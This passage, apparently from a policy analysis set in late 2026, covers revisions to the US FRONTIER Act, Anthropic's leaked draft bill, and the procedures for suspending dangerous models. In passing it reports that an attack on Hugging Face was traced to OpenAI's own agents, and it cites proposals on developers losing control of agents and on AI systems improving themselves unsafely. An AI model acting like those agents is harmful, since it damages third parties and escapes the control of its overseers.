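It then led to a request for new text. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems. This is the clearest case of a technical event prompting a proposed change. The same event probably also prompted the November outline's broader incident reporting and its duties on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The July bill already covered internal use in general, but by autumn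 several legislators were proposing rules specifically for recursive self-improvement.

The change to state preemption, by contrast, reflected a change in whose agreement was needed. Critics had attacked the preemption clause since June, and nothing about the technology between July and November made a floor more suitable than a ceiling. But on November 3, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trahan published her outline 16 days later. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), expected that Democrats might demand stronger safeguards rather than accept concessions from the old Congress.

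The power to order corrections is harder to assign. Under the July bill, an assessor could find a company's safeguards inadequate, but the Commerce Secretary could restrict the model only if the catastrophic risk was imminent. Otherwise, the government could only impose fines. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed to this kind of gap in September. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." The summer's incidents strengthened her argument, which the election made easier to act on.

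A maintainer should record these causes in the ledger next to the changes. A clause that responds to an incident will still be needed if the Republicans win the next election, but one that reflects a new majority may have to change back.

The July bill also shows the limits of preparation. It was ready the week OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, about as close to a crisis as a prepared text can come. On September 16, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, announced another attempt to get a vote. By early December the bill still hadn't passed, whereas the British pandemic bill became law six days after its introduction. Better upkeep wouldn't have made the July bill pass that quickly, because members of Congress disagreed about the role of the states and the attack, unlike the pandemic or the bank failures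 of 2008, left most voters' daily lives unchanged.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Like the July bill, the draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

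The main dispute was over how the government could stop a dangerous model. The two texts set the harm at nearly the same level, about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They also agree that the government should have only one way to suspend a model on these grounds. The procedures differ:

- **FRONTIER Act.** The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order, without notice if the danger is too close to wait. It lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
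- **Anthropic's draft.** The Commerce Department has to petition a federal court in Washington and prove its case. The developer can keep offering the model until a judge orders a suspension.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the criticism of the draft. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it made a model much harder to block and set no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock expected such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry."

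Anthropic defended the policies as "sensible" and in line with a framework it had already published, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The company has some reason to want a judge involved. Access to two of its models stopped on June 12 because of American export controls, and the company restored it on July 1. That interruption and the company's dispute with the Department of War make it easier to imagine officials misusing a power to suspend models. But Anthropic would also benefit from a rule that makes its products hard to block, so legislators should judge the clause by its effects rather than by who wrote it.

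By October 20 the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft, calling its preemption wording "not precise enough." As Stanciuc reports it, the promise did not cover the evaluators or the court procedure, the two weaknesses Hashim had named.

The criticism of the evaluators seems stronger. A licence would be a small burden for a serious evaluator, and without one the 72-hour duty depends on people whom the laboratory chose and pays. Both sides of the suspension dispute are partly right, because review by a judge protects against abuse but may take longer than an emergency allows. A bill could let the Secretary order a suspension alone for perhaps ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

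The episode also bears on whether to keep a draft private. Obernolte and Trahan published their June text, took criticism for several weeks, and then introduced a bill that some critics preferred. Anthropic circulated its draft in confidence and received the criticism all at once, in a news story about the leak. The comparison isn't quite fair, because advocates would have been suspicious of a company's bill even if it had been published.

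A Senate draft may matter more than either, but little is known about it. The News International mentions that Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but does not give its terms. Thune will no longer lead the majority in January.

### What lapses on January 3

Any bill that a Congress hasn't passed by the end of its two-year term lapses. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when the 120th convenes. H.R. 9925 will then lose its number, its place in committee and its cosponsors. It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and those still in Congress will have to sign on again. Nobody introduced the November outline or Anthropic's draft, so they have no formal status to lose.

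Obernolte is the lead sponsor of H.R. 9925. The lapse has one advantage for Trahan, because in January she can introduce a different text under her own name.

Passing it would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted on the override, it would need 67 senators (11 more than the Democrats have) and 290 representatives (31 more). Trump has resisted rules that could slow the industry, and in March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," which is a poor fit with a floor for state laws.

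AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that legislators had no clear consensus on the core ideas and hadn't agreed whether federal rules should override state ones. Purser nevertheless told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. A sponsor who agrees with her should keep two finished preemption clauses, the floor and the narrower July ceiling, and decide beforehand what to ask for in exchange for the ceiling. An expiry date, which the June draft had, would be a sensible request. It would limit the damage if the federal numbers went out of date while the states couldn't act.

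### What a sponsor should recheck first

A bill is easiest to correct when it is reintroduced, since the sponsor has to file a new text anyway. The first items below could change whom the law covers or whether anyone can enforce it.

1. **Preemption.** The July clause bars "new" state obligations but gives no date from which to judge what is new. The official summary names SB 53 as a target even though it was already law, so the word invites a lawsuit. New York's act takes effect two days before the new Congress meets, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The clause should name a date and the laws it affects.

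2. **The thresholds.** The sponsor should recalculate 10^26 for whichever purpose the bill has and let the Under Secretary lower thresholds as well as raise them. The spending tiers will drift too. If AI budgets grow 1.9 times a year, a developer that has spent $3 billion over 36 months will reach the $10 billion tier in just under two years.

3. **The overseer.** The sponsor should settle on one office, name it once, and give it money and staff. The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to make three sets of rules, including the minimum content of safety frameworks and the licensing of assessors. If the President signed the same text on July 1, 2027, all three would be due by December 28, from an office that would first have to find its employees.

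4. **Incidents.** The bill needs another test against the July attack and any later ones, with and without the words "in a single incident." Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which Crowell & Moring summarise, is useful for comparison. It would have developers report when they lose control of an agent, when an important safeguard fails, when a model shows dangerous hacking skills, and when AI systems improve themselves in unsafe ways.

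5. **References.** The July text takes its definition of AI from section 5002 of a 2020 act and uses the same definition for "artificial intelligence model." If Congress adopts separate definitions of AI, models and systems, as the June amendment in the House Science Committee proposed, that reference may no longer work. The faulty citation of "subsection (l)" should go at the same time.

6. **Supporters.** OpenAI backed the July bill, which doesn't mean that it will back one with a floor for state laws. Statements of support belong in the ledger with the version they refer to. The sponsor should also talk to the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, whose members plan to look into the causes when AI systems malfunction and advise Congress on its response. They may be the first people to need a current text.
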